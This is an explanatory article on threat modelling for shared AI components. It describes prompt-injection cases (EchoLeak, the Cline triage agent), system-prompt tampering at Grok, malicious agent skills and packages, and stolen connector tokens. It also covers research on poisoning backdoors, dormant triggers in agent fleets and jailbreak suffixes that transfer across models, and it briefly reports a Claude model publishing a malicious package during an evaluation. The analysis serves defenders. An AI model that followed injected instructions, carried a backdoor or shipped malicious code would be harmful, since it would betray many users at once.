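# Threat modelling for AI systems where one compromise affects many users at once

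## What does it mean for one compromise to harm many users?

An AI assistant that millions of people use is largely a single system. Users have their own accounts and conversations, but the same model answers all of them, the provider puts the same standing instructions at the start of every conversation, and the same software packages and stored access tokens connect the assistant to mail, files and other services. Each of these is a shared component, a part that many users depend on, so changing it changes what all of them get. A compromise occurs when an attacker gains control of part of a system or the ability to alter it. Its reach, which security engineers often call its "blast radius", is the number of users it can affect. If the assistant is an agent, a system that acts through tools by sending mail or running code, reach also includes the number of actions that go wrong. The *International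 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly users of the leading AI systems at 700 million or more, so the reach of one compromise could be very large.

Threat modelling is the standard method for anticipating attacks. It can miss the ones that affect the most users, as two attacks on the same assistant show.

Microsoft 365 Copilot reads a user's mail and documents to answer questions about them. In 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, found that an outsider could make it leak data, and *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper named after the flaw, describes how. The attack is a prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads and the model follows them. The attacker sends the victim an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot retrieves the email during normal use, the instructions lead it to put the most sensitive details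 it can access into a web link. A Microsoft service then fetches the link automatically, which sends the details out without the victim clicking anything. The email got past Copilot's defences against these steps. Analysts writing in June 2025 found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against real victims.

The other attack is hypothetical. Suppose someone gains access to the standing instructions that Copilot receives before every conversation and adds a line that steers people who ask about payments to a fraudulent page. Every user would get the altered assistant the next time they opened it, without receiving an email. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a milder attack of this kind. Haiou, a bundle for removing the restrictions on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, also rewrote the agent's trusted instructions so that it inserted advertisements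 for a third-party service. Haiou changed only the copies that received the bundle, whereas a change at the provider would reach every copy.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of what an attacker could target in a system, who the attacker might be, what route they would take, what harm the attack would do, and what defenders do about it. Formats vary, but most have the six parts below, which differ greatly between the two attacks on Copilot.

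| Part | What it records | Theft of one user's mail | Alteration of the standing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | What needs protection | The user's mail and files | The integrity of the instructions, and through them every user's answers |
| Attackers | Who might try, and what they can already do | Anyone who can send the user an email | An insider, or an outsider with a staff member's access |
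| Entry points | Where the attacker's input gets in | The inbox | The provider's system for editing and publishing instructions |
| Trust boundaries | Where less trusted input meets a more trusted part | Between retrieved mail and the model's instructions | Between the people and software that can propose a change and the live service |
| Harms | Who loses what | One person's confidential data | Money or data, for any user who follows the altered advice |
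| Controls | What prevents, detects or limits the harm | Filters on incoming text, limits on outgoing links | Approval by a second person, release to a small share of users first, quick reversal |

In its guidance on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft advises teams to identify assets before they think about attacks. It lists the integrity of instructions, prompts and contextual data among those assets, and treats the pipeline that assembles the prompt as a security boundary in its own right.

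An analyst who follows one user's session from login to answer, marking where outside content enters, can miss an attack on the standing instructions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf, assumes a baseline attacker who controls what appears on the screen, what the agent retrieves, or what its tools return. It adds that in open deployments an attacker may also come in through shared tools. The baseline fits the mail theft well, but the standing instructions are already in place when the session begins. A filter on incoming content never examines them, and on the analyst's diagram they look like a fixed part of the system.

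*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) examines AI built into the operating system of a personal device, and its list of stakeholders begins with the user or session owner. The paper notes that a fully malicious provider could ship a hostile update, but explicitly leaves this out of scope as a general compromise of the operating system. That is defensible for a study of privacy on one device. However, an attacker who takes over an honest provider's update channel can also send the same hostile update to every device that accepts it.

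Even an analyst who does think of tampering with the instructions may score it too low. In a single session, the harm is that an assistant gives one user bad advice, which sounds moderate, and the diagram doesn't show that other users got the same advice that morning. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on how assistants affect people besides their main user, uses the category "shared AI infrastructure" for users who keep separate accounts, permissions and data but depend on common models, retrieval systems, memory or other back-end parts. To identify these users, the analyst has to draw a second diagram that starts from the shared component and lists everyone who relies on it.

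A shared component can also leak data while the customer's session looks normal. Researchers at the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and keys, then watched for anyone trying to use them. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, data leaked from at least three providers, and because those providers handled the test prompts alongside real customers' requests, the thieves almost certainly copied the real requests too. The claim about real requests is an inference, but a reasonable one.

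### Three ways of reaching many users

Altering a shared component is only one way for an attack to reach a large number of people. There are three, and each calls for a different response:

- Altering a shared component: someone edits the standing instructions, and every copy of the assistant acts on the edited text.
- Spread from unit to unit: a compromised agent sends other agents a message that compromises them, and they pass it on.
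- Reuse against separate targets: an attacker who has one email that works against Copilot sends it to fifty thousand mailboxes.

An attacker could turn the EchoLeak flaw into a mass attack by reusing the same email. Each copy would steal only one user's data, but the weakness was in Copilot itself, so an email that worked on one mailbox had a fair chance of working on the next. The attacker would still have to deliver it to every target, and a defender who recognised the email after the first thousand thefts could block the rest. An attacker who alters a shared component makes one change, and the provider's own distribution system delivers it to users. When an attack spreads from user to user, the victims pass it on.

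A compromise that spreads between agents can look the same from outside as a fault they all share. If ten thousand agents start misbehaving on the same morning, they may have infected one another, or they may all have loaded the same bad update, which engineers would call a common-cause failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which looks at much larger disasters, makes the same distinction for power, transport and other services that depend on AI. A common weakness may make several services fail under similar conditions, or trouble in one service may bring down another, and correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. The two cases need different responses, because cutting the links between agents does nothing about a bad update they have all installed, and withdrawing an update does not stop a message that agents are still forwarding.

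*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a compromise can reach a fleet, meaning all the deployed copies of an agent that share a component. It studies a hidden rule that lies dormant in agents until something triggers it. The rule can arrive inside a model or add-on that everyone installs, enter clean agents after release through shared memory, configuration or retrieved documents, or pass from one agent to another. The first two routes work through shared components, and the third is spread. Reuse against separate targets falls outside this account, because an ordinary prompt injection needs no dormant rule. The paper points out that scanning releases, filtering prompts and blocking messages between agents each leave some other route open.

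Matsuoka also separates the number of agents an attack reaches from the damage it does. In his scenario, a company runs the same agent on developers' laptops, on test servers and in cloud administration. All of them may pick up the rule, but some can only draft text, while others hold credentials that let them delete files and backups. The scenario is hypothetical. Researchers have demonstrated the individual mechanisms, mostly in controlled tests, but Matsuoka found no public record up to 5 August 2026 of the whole sequence happening.

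Some attacks fall between the three routes. *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, describes an experiment in which one malicious developer ran a back-end service used by ten separately operated agents, each belonging to a different developer. Over fifteen runs per model, the service compromised an average of 8.5 of the ten agents when they ran on GPT-5.4-mini, 9.8 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.9 on Codestral-2508. The service was in one sense a shared component with nearly total reach, but it had ten endpoints, each with its own attack, so the result does not show that a single payload works on everybody. The set-up also sent every agent to one of those endpoints, so the figures measure how often an agent is compromised once it meets an attack, not how many agents would meet one in ordinary use.

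### Attack and accident

A provider can cause much of this damage by accident. An engineer who garbles the standing instructions affects the same users as an intruder who edits them, and much of the clean-up is the same, since the provider has to find the change, undo it, and work out who acted on bad answers in the meantime. Defenders can therefore learn from past bad updates how many users a component actually reaches and how long it takes to restore. An attack may be worse than the accident it resembles, because an attacker can also target the means of recovery. This is possible in Matsuoka's scenario, where the agents' credentials also give access to the backups.

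The rate at which accidental faults get past a provider's checks does not predict how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose two checks stand between a change and the users, and each misses one faulty change in a hundred. If the checks fail independently, one faulty change in ten thousand gets past both, and a provider with a long record of updates could test that figure. An attacker, however, does not pick changes at random and, given time, can look for one that passes both checks.

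Reach also affects the probabilities of mistakes and attacks differently. A mistake is no more likely in a component with a hundred million users than in one with a hundred, and may be less likely because more people check the work. An attack is more likely because the larger number of users attracts attackers. A provider that releases each change to 1% of users first will catch many accidental mistakes, because they tend to cause noticeable problems immediately, but it would miss a malicious rule that stays dormant until every user has it.

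A threat model needs to cover both attacks and accidents, and to estimate the likelihood of each separately. Microsoft asks teams to model both, but the accidents it lists are mostly user errors, such as trusting a wrong answer or using the system in a way its designers never intended. It does not list faulty updates by the provider, which can affect far more users.

### Single points of failure

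The nearest thing to an official statement of the concern is a report by Bengio and colleagues that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. Bengio and colleagues write that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields that together affect billions of people. A fault in one model can pass to every application that uses it, so a single vulnerability can cause failures in several sectors at once. Buying from several suppliers may give less protection than one would hope, because models that different companies developed separately seem to process information in similar ways and so may share weaknesses. They add that developers and regulators struggle to see everything a model is used for, which makes thorough testing before release very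 difficult, and that repairs after release disrupt the work that depends on the model.

The passage is short and does not estimate how likely such a failure is. It does not distinguish faults from vulnerabilities, so a reader cannot tell how much of the worry concerns attackers. It appears among problems of institutional coordination, far from the report's discussion of cyberattacks. The report's glossary defines threat modelling without mentioning how many people an exploit would affect.

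The subject here is an event with a beginning, a route and a countable set of victims. This is narrower than "systemic risk", a term Bengio and colleagues use to discuss gradual changes in employment and in people's capacity to think and decide for themselves, and which EU law defines differently. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish four levels of systemic risk, of which only two come close to this subject: the failure of one widely adopted model and the correlated failure of several. Even at those levels, they have biased decisions in hiring and lending in mind as much as events of this kind.

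## Which shared parts let one attack reach many users?

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, uses the term "AI supply chain" for everything that goes into building and running an AI system, including training data, model weights, software libraries, the documents it retrieves, cloud hosting and the channels that deliver updates. It warns that a compromise in this chain can cause the same failure at otherwise unrelated organisations.

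A provider can reverse an edit to the standing instructions in minutes, but every user who opens the assistant before then gets the edited version. Poisoned training data may take months to reach anyone and go unnoticed for even longer. Because the shared parts differ in these ways, a threat model needs to record, for each one, who can change it, how fast a change reaches users, how anyone would notice, and whether the provider can undo the harm.

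### Training data and weights

Training a language model on an enormous amount of text sets its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Much of that text comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page has some chance of getting it into the training data. Security researchers call planting harmful training text "poisoning". The usual aim is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker trained it to do.

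Earlier studies mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common ratio. The other half, all in the two smallest sizes, trained on either half or twice as much. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran each combination three times.

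The backdoor makes a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on all four model sizes with 250. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text, and successful attacks produced a rise of more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

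For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the attacker had needed 0.1%, they would have had to supply roughly 155,000 documents of that length. One person could write and publish 250 documents, but producing 155,000 would take a large operation.

The experiment falls well short of an attack on a real assistant. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour that Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it without further training. Providers train their models further to make them helpful and safe, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive that training. In another of their experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German.

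In another experiment, which came closer to real harm, they used fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training, to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. To do this to a commercial model, however, an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, perhaps through one of the contractors who supply it, because publishing a web page would not be enough.

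In its account of the work, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that the finding helps attackers less than one might think, because their main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data rather than producing enough of it. That seems right for a provider that selects its data carefully. It is less reassuring for one that uses most of the public web, and Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

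A backdoor in a model's weights would be present in every copy of the model and in the products other companies build on it, but it would affect only the conversations in which its trigger appears. To reach many users, an attacker would have to put the trigger in front of many assistants. Anthropic gives the example of placing it on web pages that assistants are likely to read.

Poisoned text has no effect on users until the provider trains and releases a new model. Normal testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the tests don't contain the trigger. If someone does find one, the provider can return to an older model or train again, but both are costly. An intruder who could replace the finished weights would not have to wait for a training run, since the altered model would reach users as soon as the provider deployed it. A company that has published its weights cannot recall the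 copies people have downloaded.

### The system prompt and configuration

The standing instructions at the start of each conversation, usually called the system prompt, are much easier to change than the weights. They are ordinary text, so an employee with the right access can edit them without retraining the model. The new version takes effect with the next conversation.

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, and Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. On 16 May, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" (The Decoder, 2025). Its statement, carried by IT-Online, said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against xAI's internal policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds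 that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

Nobody has published a count of the people who saw the altered answers. But the case shows that one person with access could change what a widely used chatbot told the public, and that a review process did not stop them. xAI promised a stricter review, public copies of its prompts and a 24-hour monitoring team.

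The change was also unusually easy to notice, because Grok posts its replies in public and kept returning to the same inflammatory subject. If an assistant that replies in private began recommending a particular payment service to people who asked about payments, each user would see one plausible answer and have nothing to compare it with. The altered Codex instructions in Drimel's example, which inserted advertisements, were closer to this kind of attack. Changes to other shared settings, such as loosening a filter or giving an assistant access to one more tool, could be even harder to spot, because the assistant's answers might look the same as before.

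Restoring the old text is simple if the company keeps earlier versions. But this doesn't help people who have already acted on a bad answer, and the provider can find them only if it recorded who received which version.

### Software packages and agent skills

Developers usually build an assistant partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of software installed from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone who holds a project's publishing credentials can release a new version under its name. A malicious release reaches only the computers that install or update the package while that release is available, whereas an edit to a system prompt reaches everyone who uses the assistant.

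#### Cline, February 2026

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of the AI coding assistant Cline's command-line tool on npm. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), reports that the company released a corrected version by 11:23, about eight hours later. According to The Hacker News, the security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the unauthorised version in that time.

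The attacker's only change from the previous release was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the users had not asked for. A researcher at another security firm, Endor Labs, judged the overall impact low despite the download count. However, the attacker could have added a harmful instruction instead, and the same 4,000 downloads would have delivered it.

The token became vulnerable through an AI agent that Cline set up in December 2025 to sort incoming bug reports. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent could run commands, so a prompt injection in a report's title could make it run an attacker's code. The agent had few permissions, but it shared a storage area with the process that published new releases, and through that an attacker could reach the publishing credentials. The agent therefore gave outsiders a route to everyone who installed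 Cline, which an analyst would have missed by considering only the agent's own limited access and few internal users.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the vulnerable process within half an hour. While replacing its credentials, however, it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page it used to check the deletion showed no active tokens. Somebody used the exposed token eight days later.

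Cline's code editor extensions were unaffected. Khan had warned that a malicious release of an extension would run on the machine of every developer who had automatic updates turned on. Automatic updating would remove most of the protection that users get from updating slowly.

#### The skills.sh campaign, July 2026

Agent skills are a newer kind of package, containing instructions and sometimes code that tell an AI agent how to do a particular task. Registries distribute skills much as they distribute software. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel.

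The attacker copied a family of skills for an AI tool called Paperclip and published them under a similar name. The copies began collecting installs on 5 July 2026, when they were still harmless. On 11 July the attacker changed the copies' set-up guide so that agents following it would download and run a program that stole passwords and keys. The copies appeared on the registry's trending list that day and again later in the month. Zenity Labs noticed them late on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then the registry's counters for the family added up to more than 1.7 million installs.

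The number of unique victims behind that total of 1.7 million installs is unknown. Zenity Labs says the counters do not record unique users, and that many of the skills refer to one another. Several skills had nearly 300,000 installs each, and six of them were on the trending list on 11 July. Six times 300,000 is 1.8 million, so a large part of the total could come from the same users or automated systems installing the whole family of skills. Some installs also date from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean.

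The same attacker published two ordinary packages on PyPI in July, and security researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks, probably in part because they contained little for a malware scanner to find. Their main files described legitimate tasks, and the harmful command was in a second document that the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip. Checking the skills when they first appeared would not have helped either, because the attacker had not yet changed anything.

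Removing the skills from the registry left the installed copies in place. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users have to delete those copies themselves.

#### Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026

On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI withdrew the first after 31 minutes. The attacker still had publishing access and uploaded the second two minutes later. PyPI removed that one after about eight minutes.

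The malware ran whenever Python started on an affected computer, even if nobody used the toolkit, and the toolkit kept working normally. It collected stored passwords and keys and requested new access tokens from cloud services. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* credits three security firms with detecting the two versions. None of the firms' reports explains how the attacker obtained the right to publish.

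The attack lasted less than an hour, but the clean-up took much longer. Reinstalling a clean version does not stop an attacker from using stolen credentials, and StepSecurity warned that replacing stored passwords does not cancel access tokens a cloud service has already issued. Microsoft told affected developers to rebuild their working environments and replace every credential those environments could reach, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. At the end of November, Microsoft still could not say when it would reopen the toolkit's source code repository.

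### Connectors and stored access tokens

An assistant that reads a user's mail or updates a company's customer records needs permission from the service that holds them. The service usually grants this by issuing an access token, a string of characters that the assistant presents in place of a password. The company that runs the connector between the assistant and the service stores these tokens for all its customers. Anyone who steals them can use the connector's access to every customer's data at once, without altering any software or getting users to install or open anything.

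Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, could connect to customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, reports that intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that linked Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications. Between 8 and 18 August, an attacker used the tokens to copy data out of Salesforce accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group described the exports as systematic and large.

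Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. This figure counts organisations the attacker may have been able to reach. CyberScoop made the stronger claim that the campaign had compromised hundreds of Salesforce customers. Both claims may be true, but a threat model that uses the figure of 700 should record it as exposure.

A theft of this kind is hard for a customer to detect because the requests come from an application the customer has approved, carry a valid token, and are for records the application is allowed to read. Their volume may reveal the attacker. In the Drift case, the first intrusion at Salesloft came months before the thefts from its customers, so an investigation that began with the August exports would have missed the start of the attack.

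The company or the connected service can quickly revoke tokens to stop further access, but this doesn't retrieve data already stolen. McDermott says some affected companies believed the attacker wanted customer contact and support information for later attacks, so the harm may continue after the tokens stop working. Google advised organisations to review every application connected to their Drift accounts and replace the credentials for each one, which was a much larger job than reconnecting to Salesforce.

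A token's permissions also limit what a thief can do with it. A token that can only read a calendar exposes less than one that can export a company's customer database, even if the same connector stores both. Two connectors with the same number of customers may therefore have the same reach but differ greatly in the harm they could cause.

### Retrieved content and shared memory

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer. If a whole company searches the same collection, one altered page can affect everyone whose question retrieves it, whereas a message planted in one person's mailbox, as in the EchoLeak attack, affects that person. Some systems also have a memory that several users or agents share, so a note saved during one person's session can influence another's.

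More people can often add text to the document stores an assistant reads than to any other shared part. Employees may be able to edit an internal wiki without review, customers can write support tickets, and suppliers send in manuals and notices. The people who set up the assistant may not have realized that these writers have some control over it.

Thapa and colleagues give a hypothetical example from an electricity grid. The company that runs the transmission lines uses an assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices to sort incidents and plan maintenance. An attacker alters one of these sources, or a model update. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools that rely on the same information may repeat the error, making its origin harder to trace. No incident backs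 up the example, though each step is an ordinary use of a retrieval system.

An altered document can affect answers as soon as the system adds it to its index, but how many users it reaches depends on what they ask. A false emergency procedure might do nothing for months and then reach every operator on shift during a storm. If the assistant shows its sources, someone who checks them may notice the altered document. Deleting the document is easy, but the assistant may have copied its content into summaries or saved memories, which need a separate search.

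### Hosting

Many companies that offer an AI assistant rent computers from a cloud provider to run the model, or send their users' requests to another firm that runs it for them. An intruder at the supplier could read requests, alter answers or shut the service down. This would affect every user whose requests pass through the compromised part, including users of different companies that don't know they share a supplier.

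Customers are unlikely to notice such a theft unless they plant fake passwords in their requests, as Dragos did. After a leak, the host can rebuild its servers, but customers still have to work out what they sent, which for a busy assistant could mean reviewing months of conversations.

Hosting is also the shared part that customers usually know least about. A company can list its own packages and tokens, but it may not know which data centre handled a request, who else used the same machines, or whether its supplier passed the request on to another supplier.

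### Downloads, installs, exposed accounts and victims

Reports of these incidents use several kinds of count, and confusing them can change an estimate of reach a thousandfold.

A download means a computer fetched a copy of a package. Automated build systems may fetch the same package many times a day, and security scanners download new releases to inspect them. But a company may also download a package once and pass it to hundreds of its own machines. An install counter, such as the one on skills.sh, goes up each time someone adds an item, so a person who adds six skills counts six times. An exposed account or organisation is one the attacker could have reached. It is a confirmed victim if someone has checked and found that the attacker took data or did other harm.

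In the Microsoft case, OX Security gave the package's monthly downloads as 192,534. That figure covers all versions of the toolkit, as IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* explains, and it does not show how often anyone installed the two malicious ones. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) gives its readers the same warning. A better estimate multiplies the usual rate of downloads by the time the bad versions were available:

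expected downloads ≈ downloads per hour × hours available

TechRadar puts the rate at about 287 downloads an hour. The two versions were available for 31 and 8 minutes, so they were downloaded about 187 times in total. TechRadar's estimate of around 150 fits the first version alone. Either way, the monthly figure overstates exposure by a factor of about a thousand. The same article says the attacker distributed malware to "hundreds of thousands of developers", which is impossible at that download rate.

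The estimate of 187 is uncertain because it depends on people downloading the package at a steady rate throughout the day and on a new version attracting the usual share of downloads. It also doesn't measure how many downloads led to a theft. For that, Python had to start on the affected machine, the machine had to hold something worth stealing, and the data had to get out. TechRadar wrote that nobody knew whether any developer had lost secrets. According to the published evidence, the package had 192,534 monthly downloads, the malicious versions had perhaps 187 downloads, and there were no confirmed victims.

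*Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes a malicious package that one of Anthropic's Claude models published on PyPI during a security evaluation. The package ran on 15 real systems within an hour. That count includes a security company's malware scanner.

Zenity Labs makes a similar distinction in its advice to people who may have used the malicious skills. It recommends treating the agent and its computer as compromised if the harmful code ran, and treating installation alone as an exposure to investigate.

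A small count of affected machines can also mislead, because harm can spread beyond the machines that ran the code. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes an incident in which a malicious version of Nx Console, a code editor add-on with about 2.2 million installs, was available for roughly 18 minutes. GitHub named it as the source of an intrusion in which the attacker copied about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories. The install count is a poor guide to how many people received the bad version, but 18 minutes was long enough to reach at least one machine with valuable access. An attacker who steals publishing credentials can also release malicious versions of other packages, and some malware does this automatically.

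The download formula also fails for parts that reach users without any installation. Suppose an assistant has 700 million weekly users, each of whom opens it once a week at a random time. If an attacker altered its system prompt for 31 minutes, as long as the first Microsoft version was available, about 2.2 million users would receive the altered prompt. The Microsoft package had about 150 downloads in the same length of time. Most of that gap comes from the size of the user base, but how the change reaches users also matters. A computer that already has a clean package can keep using it, while an assistant loads its system prompt again in every conversation.

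### How the components compare

The times in this table are typical and vary between providers.

| Component | How fast a change reaches users | Who is affected | What the provider can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months, with the next model | Users whose conversations contain the trigger | Little, short of retraining or returning to an older model |
| Weights | As soon as the provider puts the altered file into service | All users of that model | The provider can restore its own copy, but not copies that others have downloaded |
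| System prompt and configuration | With the next conversation | Everyone who uses the assistant before the correction | The text, within minutes, but not what users did on bad advice |
| Software packages | With the next install or automatic update | Those who install or update while the bad version is available | The release, within minutes to hours, but users must replace stolen credentials |
| Agent skills | When an agent next installs or follows the skill | Users whose agents follow the altered instructions | The registry listing, but users must delete installed copies |
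| Connectors and tokens | Immediately, with no update | Every customer whose token the attacker holds | Future access, but not the loss of copied data |
| Retrieved content and shared memory | Once the system has indexed or saved it | Users whose questions bring it up | The original entry, though copies may remain in summaries and memories |
| Hosting | Immediately | Every customer whose requests pass through the compromised part | The servers, but not the loss of leaked requests |

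## Can an attack spread to other models and agents?

Whether an attack works on other models is a separate question from whether it spreads between agents. An email that works against every assistant on the market still has to reach each mailbox. A message that agents forward to one another can spread through a whole fleet even if it works on only one model, as long as the fleet runs that model. A company might buy a second model from another supplier to avoid relying on one, but this helps only if an attack that breaks the first fails on the second. It might also cut the links between its agents to stop a compromised agent from infecting the rest, which helps only if compromises travel along those links.

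### One attack against many models

Researchers who test AI models for weaknesses usually report how often an attack breaks a given model, or how often an attack built for one model also breaks another. Neither figure tells a defender how many different attacks it would take to break most of the models in use. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure that does. An analyst chooses a pool of models and the share of them that has to fail, then finds the smallest set of distinct inputs that together break at least that share:

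systemic adversarial robustness = smallest number of inputs that suffices ÷ number of models in the pool

A low score means a few attacks are enough. The inputs are all altered versions of one original, such as a picture or a harmful request, and the researchers average the score over many originals.

With ten models and a target of 90%, an attacker has to break nine. If one input breaks five models and another breaks four of the rest, two inputs are enough and the score is 0.2. If every successful input breaks only one model, the attacker needs nine inputs and the score is 0.9. Someone who attacked each model separately could break at least nine in either case, so testing one model at a time might not reveal the difference. If no set of inputs reaches the target, the score is 1 by definition.

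The score counts every model equally, regardless of its number of users. If one of the ten models serves most of the users, an input that breaks only that model could do more harm than one that breaks the other nine. A threat model would also need to record how many people use each model.

Finding the smallest set of inputs exactly is impractical for large models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for one input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. Their estimate may be too high but not too low, since a better search might find a smaller set. If each step found the best possible input, the estimate for nine models would be at most 1 + ln 9, or about 3.2, times the true number. Nobody can check how close a real search comes to the best input, so the error could be larger.

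The researchers first tried the measure on three pools of 20 small models that recognise handwritten digits. In the least diverse pool, the models had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. In the most diverse pool, their training and design varied too. The researchers looked for slightly altered images that would change the models' answers, and they needed substantially more of them for the most diverse pool than for the other two.

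Next they trained the 20 diverse models on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher model. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. Afterwards, it took fewer altered images to break 85% of the pool, although each model on its own was about as hard to break as before.

Developers of open language models often distil them from a few leading ones, so the researchers repeated the test on pools of six and eight open models. They looked for pieces of text that, when added to a harmful request, would make the models answer it. They compared the original models with versions trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, and then with versions trained on output from Claude Opus as well. (The paper gives the Opus version as 4.5 in some places and 4.6 in others.) The table shows the average number of added texts needed to break every model in the pool, over 100 harmful requests. Where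 the search failed to break the whole pool, the average counts one text per model.

| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The eight models came from five developers, and most of their loss came with the first teacher. The six models lost most with the second. Breaking three of the six took an average of 1.2 texts at the start and 1.0 at the end, so by then one text was nearly always enough. But the paper's appendix lists those six as having no safety training, which makes them a poor guide to commercial assistants.

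Some of the loss may also have come from individual models becoming easier to break. In a third pool, of ten smaller models, the score for breaking 85% of the pool fell by 15.0% after distillation, while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%.

The experiments differ from an attack on a popular assistant in two ways. The main search needed each model's internal probabilities, which an outsider can get from an open model but usually not from a commercial one. The attacks also made a model answer harmful requests, which an attacker normally does in their own conversation. To learn how many users one attack could harm, researchers would have to apply the same measure to prompt injections against other people's assistants.

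### Models that make the same mistakes

Choosing models from different companies that don't share a teacher, as these results might suggest, may not be enough. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and asked each what it would buy or sell. A sensible trader buys when the price is below an asset's true value and sells when it is above, so they subtracted the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and value. They then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

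The remainders matched more closely in pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two capable models from different companies are more alike in this respect than two weaker models from the same company. Averaging the decisions of many such models would remove only about half of the variance, no matter how many were added.

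The finding about companies is weaker than it sounds. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the results are not independent, and a test that assumes they are will make them look more certain than they should. The link with ability could still be real, but seven models are weak evidence for it.

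The remainders may not be mistakes either, and two models that trade alike may still be vulnerable to different attacks. In a second experiment, which comes closer to an attack, Ross and colleagues ran simulated markets in which some or all of the traders were AI agents, and every agent read the same eight pieces of commentary each round. In one version, all eight pieces said the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. When AI agents made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

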